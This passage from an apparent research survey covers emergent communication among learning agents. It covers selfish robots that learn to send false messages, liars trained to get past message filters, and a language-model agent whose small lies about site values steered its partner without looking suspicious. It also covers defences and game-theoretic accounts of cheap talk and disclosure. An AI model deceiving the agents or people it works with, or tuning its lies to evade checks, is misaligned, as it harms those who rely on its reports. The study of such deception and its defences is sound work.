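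Ideally, a model would infer the message $m$ from both agents' internal states, $s^A$ and $s^B$. Neither agent can see the other's state, so the researchers use an approximation:

$$q(m\mid s^A,s^B)\approx C\,q(m^A\mid s^A)\,q(m^B\mid s^B).$$

$C$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The product is large only for messages that fit both agents' states. In practice, each agent trains its world model to predict its own observations and uses a contrastive loss like Lo and colleagues' to match its messages to its partner's from the same moment. No task reward trains these messages, so they are representational, but the listener still influences them because each agent moves its messages towards its partner's.

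When acting, each agent compares its own recent messages with those it received and uses whichever set better explains its past observations. This can filter out messages that conflict with what the agent saw. It protects less against false claims about things the agent can't see, which are what it most needs messages about.

Nomura and colleagues tested two agents that jointly moved a point along a star-shaped curve. When both agents could see the full position, communication made little difference. When one agent saw the horizontal position precisely and the vertical position only roughly, and the other saw the reverse, agents with a joint model coordinated best, followed by communicating agents and then agents trained independently. The advantage over independent agents grew as the observations became less precise.

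Switching off messages after training made little difference unless each agent could see nothing in one direction. This suggests that some of the advantage came from learning a shared code during training rather than from exchanging messages while acting.

The communicating agents' messages also matched the point's actual movements more closely than the joint model's, even though the joint model coordinated better. Nomura and colleagues suspect that the agents made poor use of the information in these messages because they learned only by copying expert demonstrations, never from their own failures. The agents in Takayama and colleagues' system do learn from reward. They also predict upcoming messages and exchange messages inside the imagined episodes they use for practice.

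### Training one message on reward and description

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, adding reward to autoencoded messages often made performance worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interact in World Latent for Team Coordination*, had more success when they combined the two training signals. For agent $i$, they minimise

$$L=L_{\text{reward}}+\lambda\,\lVert D(m_i)-s_i\rVert^2.$$

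The decoder $D$ is trained to recover $s_i$ from the message $m_i$. $s_i$ contains information about the wider situation that the simulator reveals only during training, whereas Lin and colleagues' agents reconstruct features of their own views. In this method, agents also combine information from their neighbours before producing the final message, so it can cover things no single agent sees.

On a task where two robot dogs had to pass through a narrow gate, these agents succeeded 99.3% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the best baseline. Removing the reconstruction term lowered performance on most tasks, and adding it to two existing communication systems usually improved their performance. These two results are stronger evidence for combining the signals than the comparison with other systems, because those systems also use different networks.

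Lee and colleagues also built a version that sends no messages after training. Each agent learns to reconstruct both $s_i$ and the message from its own observation. This version earned a higher average reward than the messaging version on eight of ten tasks, though some margins were small and each task had only four runs. As with MABL, agents may gain much of the benefit of communication during training.

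The reconstruction term encourages accurate description but does not guarantee it. If a sender could gain from misleading its listener, reward would encourage inaccurate messages, and $\lambda$ would determine how strongly the reconstruction term counteracted this.

### What a capable agent must know

Reward can teach an agent a great deal about its environment even when it isn't explicitly trained to learn a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned how its environment behaves, and that an observer can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices.

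The theorem applies to an environment that has finitely many states and fixed rules, and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the whole state, have at least two actions, and always make the same choice given the same history and goal. It must also handle goals made of up to $n$ subgoals, succeeding at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then, for $n>1$,

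$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with a probability of one half, a perfect agent that handles 51 subgoals gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one must handle 101 subgoals for the same guarantee.

The observer recovers the probabilities by repeatedly offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. One goal might require an action to succeed at least 30 times in 50 attempts, and the other fewer than 30 times. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve. The observer can estimate how often the action works by varying the threshold and finding where the agent's preference changes.

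Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The procedure worked well on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But they also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the scout in the original road game, whose task ends after one choice. It also doesn't directly cover most agents trained to communicate, which see only part of the situation and learn a single task.

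The theorem suggests that more general agents can have a large gap between what they know and what they say, like the gap between the hidden states and messages of CommNet's cars. A scout that earned tolls and was also competent at many other goals might send "left" every day. Its choices among those other goals could still reveal how often landslides block each road, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would reveal which road the scout saw was clear on a particular morning.

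## A self-interested robot that learns to send false messages

The toll-collecting scout would learn to mislead because it profited from the driver's mistakes. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained simulated robots in a similar position. They first trained a team to communicate. They then replaced one member with an agent that earned reward only for itself, and trained it while the rest of the team stayed fixed. Finally, they let the team adapt. The selfish agent learned to send false messages, even though the training did not directly reward them.

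### How the selfish agent's reward shapes its messages

Each robot sees only the area around it. Its network encodes this view as a list of numbers and sends it to the robots within range, which combine the messages they receive before choosing their moves. Because the numbers are continuous, training can pass gradients from the listener's network back through the message to the sender's, as in DIAL.

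Blumenkamp and Prorok train the selfish agent with a policy gradient that covers its teammates' actions as well as its own:

$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_j\nabla_\theta\log\pi^j(a^j\mid z)\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the selfish agent's parameters, $a^j$ is the action of robot $j$, and $z$ is what all the robots observe. $A$ measures how much better the selfish agent did than expected. The sum runs over every robot because the selfish agent's messages affect what the others do. If a teammate turns left and the selfish agent then does better than expected, the update changes the selfish agent's message so that the teammate becomes more likely to turn left in that situation.

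The original team learned from the same sum, but with every robot's reward included, so the robots learned to send messages that helped each other. An outside attacker using this method would need a copy of the listeners' networks.

### Three tasks

In the coverage task, six robots explore a 24 by 24 grid on which 40% of the squares are obstacles. A robot earns a reward of 1 for entering a square that no robot has visited. In split coverage, a wall with one gap divides the grid. The robots start on the left but earn reward only for squares on the right. In path planning, 16 robots share a 12 by 12 grid, and each has its own goal. Two robots can't occupy the same square. A robot earns 1 for every step, out of 50, that it spends on its goal.

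While all the agents cooperated, messages raised the average return from 63.2 to 67.1 in coverage, from 38.9 to 52.9 in split coverage, and from 22.4 to 29.1 in path planning. The next table shows the results after the selfish agent joined. Each figure is an average over 100 episodes, with one standard deviation.

| Task | Robot | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sends messages | After the team re-adapts |
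|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Selfish agent | 45.5 ± 10.0 | 103.7 ± 21.1 | 32.9 ± 13.3 |
| Coverage | Each teammate | 58.6 ± 2.3 | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 60.8 ± 2.7 |
| Split coverage | Selfish agent | 27.6 ± 9.4 | 90.9 ± 15.0 | 10.4 ± 6.8 |
| Split coverage | Each teammate | 47.5 ± 1.9 | 34.8 ± 3.0 | 50.8 ± 1.4 |
| Path planning | Selfish agent | 17.8 ± 19.8 | 37.7 ± 10.1 | 5.6 ± 13.8 |
| Path planning | Each teammate | 28.0 ± 6.6 | 8.9 ± 4.3 | 27.1 ± 5.0 |

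Sending messages more than doubled the selfish agent's return in every task. In the two coverage tasks, the gain was almost entirely a transfer of reward from its teammates. In split coverage, the selfish agent gained 63.3 and its five teammates together lost 63.5. The robots eventually visit nearly every square, so the messages mainly changed who got there first. In path planning, the selfish agent gained about 20 while its 15 teammates together lost about 287, because a robot delayed on the way to its goal loses reward that nobody else collects.

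The team's recovery is harder to measure. Blumenkamp and Prorok say the re-adapted team performs on a par with the purely cooperative one, but the two teams' coverage figures don't seem comparable. Six robots averaging 67.1 squares each would have covered 403, but the grid has only about 346 free squares, so the figure fits an average over five robots better. The comparison with a silent selfish agent doesn't have this problem, and by that standard the team recovered in all three tasks.

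The spreads describe differences between episodes, not between training runs, so they don't show how reliably a new selfish agent would learn the same behaviour. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, repeated the training on the coverage task with the same code and found the same kind of harm. In their rerun, the selfish agent stayed fixed while the team adapted again. The team's recovery shows that a team can learn to cope with one particular selfish agent, but it doesn't show what would happen if that agent could adapt in response.

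Blumenkamp and Prorok also tested the selfish agent in a setting where it had nothing to compete for. They put it alone on one side of a wall and its teammates on the other, with the communication channel still connecting them. In this setting, its messages did not affect any agent's return.

### Decoding as a test of truthfulness

To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok collected 50,000 pairs of observations and messages from the cooperative robots and trained a decoder to rebuild the observation from the message. The decoder recovered the squares each robot had covered, or the location of its goal, from new messages sent by cooperative robots. When given the selfish agent's messages, it produced maps and goals that didn't match what the agent had observed, so the researchers concluded that the agent was sending false information.

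The decoder's failure alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because the decoder would also fail on accurate messages in an unfamiliar code. Suppose every scout in a region sends 0 for the left road, and a newcomer sends 0 for the right. A decoder trained on the local scouts would misread every message from the newcomer, even though the newcomer is describing the road accurately in its own code.

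A new decoder trained on the suspect's own messages wouldn't show whether it is deceiving its listeners either. A scout that always names the blocked road is just as predictable as the newcomer, so a decoder could learn to recover the clear road from its messages. The two scouts differ in how their listeners understand them and in who gains from the misunderstanding.

Other results fill this gap. The teammates' networks were fixed, so the teammates kept interpreting every message in the team's code. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another decoder on the teammates' internal summaries of the messages to recover each teammate's estimate of which squares the whole team had covered. These estimates became wrong when the selfish agent sent messages. Piazza and Behzadan made the selfish agent send correct messages instead, and the team then did about as well as when the selfish agent sent none. Most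 of the harm therefore came from the content of the messages, not from the selfish robot's presence on the grid. Together with the gains and losses in the table, these results are good evidence of manipulation, in the sense that the sender gains and the listener loses.

### A lie about food

A smaller game shows why the selfish agent did so well and then so badly. Food is equally likely to be at either of two sites, and only one agent can eat it. The sender sees where the food is and sends a message naming a site. The listener then picks a site and arrives before the sender. If the listener picks the right site, it eats the food. Otherwise, the sender does.

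Against a listener that trusts the message, a lie earns the sender 1 and the truth earns it 0. If the listener learns to ignore messages and guesses, the sender gets 0.5 on average whatever it says. More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the sender names the empty site and $q$ the probability that the listener goes to the site named. The sender's expected reward is

$$S=pq+(1-p)(1-q)=\tfrac12+2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

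While $q$ is above one half, raising $p$ raises the sender's reward, so training pushes the sender towards lying every time. The listener's reward is $1-S$, so once lies are more common than truths, the listener gains by lowering $q$. If both keep learning, they can settle only where the messages carry no information.

Blumenkamp and Prorok let only one side learn at a time. While the team was fixed, $q$ in effect stayed near 1, the best condition for a liar. During re-adaptation, the selfish agent kept lying while the team adjusted. If a sender always lies, a listener does better by going to the other site every time than by ignoring the message. The sender then gets 0, compared with 0.5 if it were ignored. This may partly explain why the selfish agent's average return ended below its silent level in all three tasks. The team may also have learned to compete better for squares. In path planning,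 the spreads are too wide for the difference to mean much.

The experiment doesn't support a general rule that reward-trained messages are false and descriptive ones are true. Task reward also trained the cooperative robots' messages, through the same kind of network, and a decoder could read them. When a robot benefits from its teammates avoiding squares it has already covered, its best strategy is to tell them which squares those are. The selfish robot learned different messages because its interests differed. Training on reward allowed the content of the messages to change, but false messages benefited the selfish robot only because its interests conflicted with those of the other robots, and only if they trusted what it sent.

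### What a fixed description leaves open

Suppose the sender in the food game must transmit an encoding of what it sees, and its designer has frozen the encoder. The sender's reward can no longer change the message, so the sender can't lie about the food. Because it then earns nothing against a trusting listener, it has a strong incentive to get around the restriction.

One way for a self-interested robot to send false messages is to replace its encoder. In *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020), the team's messages came from an autoencoder that the researchers trained without reward and then froze. A selfish agent with its own encoder still learned to manipulate the team. By the end of a coverage episode, it had covered 43.1% of the free squares, compared with 10.0% for each teammate. Training the honest robots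 to send descriptive messages didn't constrain a robot that could send something else. A designer who wants every robot to send descriptive messages has to enforce this, for example by keeping the encoder in hardware that the rest of the robot can't alter.

Attacks can still disrupt messages written in a readable code. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) build messages with a fixed algebraic rule instead of a trained encoder. The rule gives each object, attribute and value its own random vector and combines these into one message of up to about 256 numbers. Reversing the rule recovers any item from the message. Reward trains only how listeners use the messages. On one version of a coordination game called Hallway, the strongest single-step attack on messages in transit cut this system's success only from 100% to 92.7%, while a rival system designed for robustness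 fell from 99.3% to 0. But on two StarCraft maps, the same attack cut its win rate from 67.2% to 18.6% and from 79.0% to 25.1%.

These attacks distort messages that were honest when sent. A dishonest sender that knew the rule could compose a correctly formed message about food that isn't there. Being able to read the message would still help an investigator check its claim against the site afterwards.

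An attacker can also tamper with the encoder's input and leave the encoder alone. If someone feeds a robot's camera a picture of an empty site, the robot will describe an empty site. Like the report from the jammed wind gauge, its message is truthful but inaccurate. Checking that the encoder is genuine won't reveal the tampering.

The sender can also mislead the receiver by changing the scene. It might cover the food with leaves before looking at it, then transmit an accurate view of a pile of leaves, with every part of the communication system working as designed. This takes time and effort that sending a false message doesn't, so it should be less common, but a policy trained on reward could learn it wherever it increased reward.

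Finally, a sender that can't lie may be able to stay silent. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts hiding information as deception, alongside making false claims. In the food game, a sender that never transmits leaves the listener guessing and earns 0.5, so a truthful encoder that the sender can switch off only halves the gain from deception. The silence has to be uninformative, though. If the sender transmits only when the food is on the left, a listener that keeps learning will soon understand silence to mean "right".

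### Comparing reports

Most defences for listeners rely on more than one source of information. Mitchell and colleagues use the fact that robots close to each other should see related things. Their system learns how strongly two robots' observations should agree, given their relative positions. For each message, it compares three explanations. The sender may be describing its real surroundings, a possible scene unrelated to them, or an impossible scene. The listener multiplies the message's influence by the estimated probability that the message is true.

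In one test, six simulated drones each saw a small part of a picture and had to decide together whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. Without a liar, they were right 75.0% of the time. The researchers trained a liar to get past a simple filter that checked each message on its own, much like the alarm based on reconstruction error. With that filter, accuracy fell to 54.0%, barely better than guessing. When the drones instead compared the messages with one another, accuracy against the same liar was 73.5%. A liar trained specifically against this comparison reduced accuracy to 63.5%.

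On the coverage task, the comparison similarly reduced the selfish agent's share of the free squares from 43.1% to 13.6%, slightly less than a typical teammate's. A selfish agent trained with knowledge of the comparison still took 31.0%. Mitchell and colleagues point out that no filter can catch every liar without also rejecting honest messages, because a capable liar can make its messages as similar to honest ones as necessary. A filter can still limit the damage by forcing the liar to keep its messages close to the truth.

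*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a game in which one language-model agent tells another how much each site is worth, and the agent receiving the reports chooses first. The reporting agent often gave a value of 2 as 1, or 1 as 2. These small lies were enough to steer its partner away from the better sites without making the reports look suspicious.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, use voting instead. They train an agent to act on small random groups of messages. When it may face attackers, the agent chooses an action for each possible group and takes the most common one. The method requires that fewer than half the messages are false and that the groups are small. If two of nine messages are false, 21 of the 36 possible pairs contain no false message, which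 is a majority, but only 35 of the 84 possible groups of three do. For this protection, the listener must therefore base each vote on one or two messages. The groups without false messages also have to agree with each other, which they will do only if several senders know the relevant fact. If only one honest robot has seen the food, the others can outvote it.

Sending copies of a message by several routes can protect against tampering on the way, but not against a sender that lies to everyone, because every copy carries the same lie. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents pass on what their neighbours send them, so a listener can compare copies and discard those that an attacker has changed. The messages in that work are updates to what the agents are learning, not reports about the world. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Rabinovich and colleagues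 (2021) trained a network to reconstruct the original message from a corrupted one, which also helps only if some trace of the truth is available.

### Comparing words with actions

A listener can also check a message against what the sender does. Piazza and Behzadan's robots send their observations in readable form and all use the same policy, so each can work out what it would do if it saw what another robot claims to see. If the sender's action looks much worse than the one the listener would have chosen, the listener trusts the sender less. In the food game, a sender that says "left" and then walks right reveals that its message was false, but by then it is too late for the listener to eat that day.

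This check on actions kept working after the team had re-adapted. A filter trained on the team's earlier messages didn't, because re-adaptation had changed how the team encoded its messages, and the filter rejected honest ones too. The check on actions wrongly marked honest robots as untrustworthy more often than it marked the selfish one as trustworthy. It also depends on knowing how an honest robot would act, which is much harder in a team whose members have different jobs.

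Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, looked for faulty agents among simulated traffic lights that learn to share information. One test tampered with the input to some lights by inverting the queue lengths they observed. The detector combined each light's behaviour with signals from the communication network. Murimi scored it by the probability that it ranks a random faulty light as more suspicious than a random working one, so 0.5 is chance. The table compares two versions of the detector, which combine the evidence differently, with a simple check that looks only for unusual observations. Scores are averages over runs with 10%, 20% and 30% of the lights faulty.

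| Fault | Lights | Version 1 | Version 2 | Simple check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted observations | 25 | 0.752 | 0.636 | 0.620 |
| Inverted observations | 100 | 0.388 | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| Always the same action | 25 | 0.364 | 0.592 | 0.337 |
| Always the same action | 100 | 0.742 | 0.905 | 0.705 |

The detectors were good at finding lights that had stopped responding to traffic on the large grid, but much less reliable with lights that responded sensibly to false information. Murimi also gave the detectors the fraction of lights that was faulty, which wouldn't be known in practice. Cutting the flagged lights out of the network didn't reliably improve traffic, and in one condition with random noise it made things significantly worse.

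### Coping without a message

A team has to manage without a message if the listener rejects it or the sender withholds it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, found that learned communication often depends on a few links. In one system, 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the messages. They trained an adversary to find and block the most important links, then retrained the team against it so that it learned to use others. Across four tasks, this training made two communication systems 48% to 99% more robust to a learned attack than other defences did. It can reduce the harm done by a silent sender, provided another robot has the same information.

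Often no other robot does. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots controlled by large AI models, argues that a robot that hears a plausible claim from another robot should also know which robot made it, whether that robot has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. The driver in the valley can identify the scout, but has no independent evidence about the roads until it has chosen one.

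## Negotiation: when truthful messages pay and when they cost

In the food game, one agent could gain only if the other lost, but in most bargaining both can gain. Two agents that value things differently can each get more of what they want once they know each other's preferences, though an agent that reveals its preferences may also get a worse deal.

### Dividing peppers, cherries and strawberries

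Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has a private value for each kind of item, from 0 to 10 points. The agents take turns proposing what they would keep, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The number of turns varied at random between 4 and 10. With a fixed limit of 10, the first agent could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept.

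The agents had up to two channels. The proposal channel showed each agent what the other proposed to keep. A proposal had a fixed meaning under the rules because it took effect if the other agent accepted it. The free channel carried up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11, and the symbols had no meanings at the start. When only the free channel was open, agents still made proposals but couldn't see each other's, so they accepted or refused a division without knowing what it was. The symbols were cheap talk, since nothing tied them to the hidden proposal.

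Each selfish agent earned the value of its own items, while each prosocial agent earned the combined value of both agents' items. The table shows the joint reward as a share of the highest possible, averaged over 20 runs.

| Agents | Proposals | Free symbols | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Selfish agents that saw each other's proposals learned to compromise. In one game, two agents had to divide five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued these at 8, 7 and 1 points each, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. A first asked for three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries, although there was only one strawberry. Three turns later, B proposed to keep four peppers and one cherry. That division gives A 37 points and B 35, for a combined 72 out of a possible 77.

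When selfish agents could send only free symbols, they mostly repeated a single symbol, and one of the two took everything. A joint reward of 0.75 is weak evidence of cooperation, because one agent can take nearly the whole pool and still produce a similar figure. Cao and colleagues also trained a separate network to guess the agents' values from their symbols. It was right about 21% of the time for A and 25% for B, compared with 20% without the symbols.

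For prosocial agents, the same network was right 81% of the time about B's values but only 26% about A's. B had learned to report its values, and A to compare them with its own and work out the best division. The agents learned these symbols from task reward, but the symbols described the sender truthfully because both agents earned more reward that way. Using this channel raised the score only slightly, from 0.95 with no channel to 0.99. With both channels open, the agents did slightly worse than with none. Cao and colleagues suspect that because the proposals already had a meaning, training settled on an easy solution instead of the better code.

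Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. But proposals, unlike messages on the linguistic channel, have fixed meanings and also bind their sender. Either difference could explain why selfish agents succeeded with proposals. Testing non-binding proposals with fixed meanings would have separated the two explanations.

### A biased adviser with two useful messages

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a sender whose interests differ moderately from the listener's can still send useful messages, and that the best available code carries more information when their interests are closer. Cao and colleagues cite this result to explain why the selfish agents did not communicate, but they take it to mean that no communication should be expected once interests differ by a finite amount.

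Suppose an adviser observes a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A listener hears the adviser's message and picks an action $a$. The listener loses $(a-\theta)^2$, so it does best when the action equals $\theta$. The adviser loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so it does best when the action is higher than $\theta$ by a bias $b$, which we set to 0.1.

An exact report can't work. If the listener believed exact reports, an adviser that saw 0.2 would report 0.3. If the listener learned to subtract 0.1, the adviser would add 0.2, and so on. A vague report can work, because exaggerating then means jumping to a much higher category. Suppose there are two messages, "below $t$" and "above $t$". The listener's best replies are the midpoints of the two ranges, $t/2$ and $(1+t)/2$. At the boundary, the adviser must be indifferent between them, so its preferred action $t+b$ has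 to lie halfway between the replies:

$$t+b=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac t2+\tfrac{1+t}2\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\tfrac12(1-4b)=0.3.$$

The listener picks 0.15 after "below 0.3" and 0.65 after "above 0.3". An adviser that sees exactly 0.3 wants the listener to pick 0.4, which is 0.25 from both picks. One that sees 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, and one that sees 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65. No adviser gains by sending the wrong message, so both messages are accurate.

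The upper range is 0.4 longer than the lower one. With more messages, the same calculation requires each range to be $4b$ longer than the one below it. Three ranges would have lengths $x$, $x+0.4$ and $x+0.8$, which add up to more than 1 even when $x$ is zero, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two informative messages. A bias of 0.02 allows up to five. At a bias of 0.25, the boundary falls to 0, so every adviser would send the higher message and the listener would learn nothing. The same is true for any larger bias.

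With a bias of 0.1, the two-message code lowers the listener's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The adviser's average loss is always the listener's plus $b^2$, so it falls too, from 0.093 to 0.041. If the adviser had to report exactly and truthfully, the listener would lose nothing and the adviser would lose only 0.01, so the adviser would do better on average if it were unable to lie. When it can exaggerate, the listener allows for the exaggeration, and both end up with vaguer messages.

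An unreliable channel can also help. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds a 1 in 126 chance that a random message replaces the adviser's. Because the lowest message might be an error, the listener responds to it with a higher action than it otherwise would, which is closer to what the adviser wants. This makes a third message possible, and the listener's average loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300 despite the errors. The gain is small at this bias, but noise also allows some communication when the bias is between 0.25 and 0.5, where none is possible over a perfect channel.

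### Varying the conflict of interest

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix et al., 2021) tested whether learning agents can communicate when their interests only partly conflict. In its game, the sender sees its target on a circle and sends one symbol. The listener, whose target is $b$ degrees further round, sees neither target. It picks a point on the circle, and each agent's error is the angle between that point and its own target.

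When $b$ is 0°, the agents have identical interests. At 180°, moving towards one target means moving away from the other, so the two errors always add up to 180°. If the listener learns nothing from the messages, both agents' errors average 90°. Because the agents have no other way to influence each other, an average error below 90° for either agent shows that the messages carried information.

The researchers used standard methods to train separate agents at seven levels of conflict, $b$. The agents communicated when their interests partly conflicted, and their combined error grew steadily with $b$. At $b = 120°$, the information they exchanged was erratic and negligible. These results are from the best of 100 combinations of training settings at each level, so they show that communication can develop under competition, but not that it usually will.

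Noukhovitch and colleagues present this as agreement with Crawford and Sobel's theory, but that theory concerns a line, and the result changes on a circle. In both cases, a stable code needs each range to differ in length from the last by $4b$, always in the same direction. Ranges on a line can keep growing until they reach the end, but ranges on a circle would have to return to their starting length after a full turn, which is impossible unless $b$ is zero. So no code that divides the circle into ranges can be stable under conflict. This fits the agents' behaviour. They generally did not settle on one policy but kept their errors low while both continued to adjust, so the listener was gaining from a code that the sender was still changing.

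### Information that leaves the sender worse off

In a second version of the circular game, the sender sent a number rather than a symbol. Judged by combined error, these agents seemed to communicate better, but at 120° and 150° the listener found its own target almost exactly, which left the sender with an error close to $b$. The sender would have done better with messages that carried no information.

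Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation, a term they use for exploitation by either side, and reserve "communication" for cases in which both agents do better than they would without a channel. In this experiment the listener gained and the sender lost, the reverse of what happened with the selfish robot. A measure such as Lowe and colleagues' causal influence can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure who benefits.

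The way researchers choose training settings can also favour exploitation by accident. Suppose the targets are 60° apart. If the listener hits its own target, the errors are 0° and 60°, and if it picks the halfway point, they are 30° each. The total is 60° in both cases, so a researcher comparing total error has no reason to prefer the second. Noukhovitch and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the squared errors instead, which is 3,600 in the first case and 1,800 in the second. This is still a rough guide, and they found exploitation even in the best runs with numerical messages.

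The sender's losses came from a training difficulty. Its network drew each number from a bell curve and had to learn the curve's width. When the researchers had it learn the logarithm of the width instead, which is easier to train, the errors became much more even and exploitation was rarer. The sender had probably been giving information away because it learned too slowly to stop. Poor training alone can therefore make a message truthful against its sender's interest, and a better optimiser might make the sender less truthful as well as less exploitable.

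### Why the first agent kept quiet

Noukhovitch and colleagues also reran Cao and colleagues' negotiation game with selfish agents. They largely reproduced the results for visible proposals. With free symbols, however, one agent took nearly everything, as it did with no channel. In the original study, agents using free symbols had divided the items fairly evenly on average, with chaotic swings. Several weeks of work, including discussions with the original researchers, didn't resolve the difference.

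One experiment tested whether the agents were failing to find a code by replacing the free symbols with a simpler choice of whether to reveal or mask each of the three numbers in their own proposals. Agent B learned to reveal much of its proposal, while agent A, which moved first, learned to mask everything. Revealing all three numbers is an easy policy to learn, so difficulty in learning doesn't explain why A masked them.

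A can get more of the pool by hiding its proposals. When B can't see what it is accepting, it still does better to accept than to let time run out and get nothing. Once B learns to accept blindly, A can ask for the whole pool. Visible proposals lead to a nearly even split.

The researchers then changed the rules so that, to end the game, an agent had to make a proposal identical to its partner's last one instead of accepting an unseen proposal. Both agents now did badly without a channel. Free symbols improved both agents' results, although total rewards were low and training was somewhat unstable. Selfish agents can therefore learn to use cheap talk in a single game, without the repeated encounters that Cao and colleagues thought might be necessary.

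This is good evidence that a sender learns to communicate only if it can gain from doing so, but it doesn't fully explain the original failure. B took nearly everything in Cao and colleagues' runs without a channel, and adding a channel led both agents to send uninformative symbols. The new ending also makes the game more cooperative, because the agents must match each other's proposals. One of the original results suggests that the symbols sometimes mattered. When every game lasted up to 10 turns, selfish agents achieved a joint reward of 0.74 with free symbols and only 0.23 with no channel, a gap that Cao and colleagues don't explain.

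### Messages that a sender can withhold but not falsify

A sender may be unable to lie but free to stay silent, like the robot with a frozen encoder and an off switch, or a seller who can show a buyer a genuine inspection certificate. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats modeling senders this way as one of two main approaches in economics, alongside cheap talk. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* credits the central result to two 1981 papers, by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

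Suppose a product has a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it for free or stay silent. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality it expects. In the lecture notes *Module 13*, Georgiadis justifies this price by having two buyers bid against each other.

If every seller stays silent, the buyer expects the average quality and pays 2.5. Sellers with quality 3 or 4 can get more by proving their quality, so they do. The buyer now knows that a silent seller has quality 1 or 2, and pays it 1.5. A seller with quality 2 can get 2 by proving it, so it also discloses. The buyer then infers that a silent seller has quality 1, and pays it 1. The seller with quality 1 gets the same whether or not it discloses. Economists call this unravelling.

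The buyer and seller have opposite interests in the price, yet the buyer learns everything without anyone forcing the seller to disclose. This contradicts the general form of the claim made for MAMBA, that agents can't use truthful messages in mixed-motive settings. Sellers that had to broadcast their quality, as MAMBA's agents broadcast their latent states, would get the same prices as sellers who disclosed by choice.

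Unravelling requires a sender who gains from being identified, as the best of the silent sellers did at each step above. The food game has no such sender, because the sender always does best by hiding the food's location. MAMBA's designers are right about that kind of competition.

Disclosure doesn't make sellers richer on average, either. Every seller received 2.5 before disclosure, and they now receive 1, 2, 3 and 4, which also average 2.5. A seller who had to commit to a policy before learning its quality would be indifferent between always disclosing and always staying silent. Once it knows that its quality is high, it gains by disclosing, at the expense of the sellers who stay silent and now receive a lower price.

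### Where disclosure stops

If proof costs money, the process can end early. Suppose proof costs 0.6 and a silent seller initially receives 2.5. The seller with quality 4 discloses and keeps 3.4, which lowers the price a silent seller receives to 2. The seller with quality 3 then discloses and keeps 2.4, which lowers that price to 1.5. A seller with quality 2 would keep only 1.4 after paying for proof, so qualities 1 and 2 stay hidden. Sellers now keep 2.2 on average, less than the 2.5 they would get if none disclosed. Instead of money, a robot might spend battery power or time on a shared radio channel.

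Silence is also harder to interpret if the sender may know nothing. *Certification Design with Common Values* describes a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye, in which sellers of poor products hide among sellers who don't know their quality. Suppose half of all sellers don't know, and can't prove that they don't. If informed sellers with quality 1 or 2 also stay silent, the average quality behind silence is

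$$\frac{\tfrac12\times2.5+\tfrac18\times1+\tfrac18\times2}{\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac18}\approx2.17.$$

A seller with quality 2 now does better by staying silent, while one with quality 3 still discloses. This exception is important for agents with partial observability. A scout that says nothing may be hiding a landslide, but it may also have failed to see it, or its message may have been lost. The less often the scout sees the road, the less its silence suggests that it is hiding something.

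A buyer can also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. If it keeps paying 2.5 to silent sellers, only sellers with quality 3 or 4 disclose, and the buyer pays 2.5 for undisclosed products with an average quality of 1.5. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested people in a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

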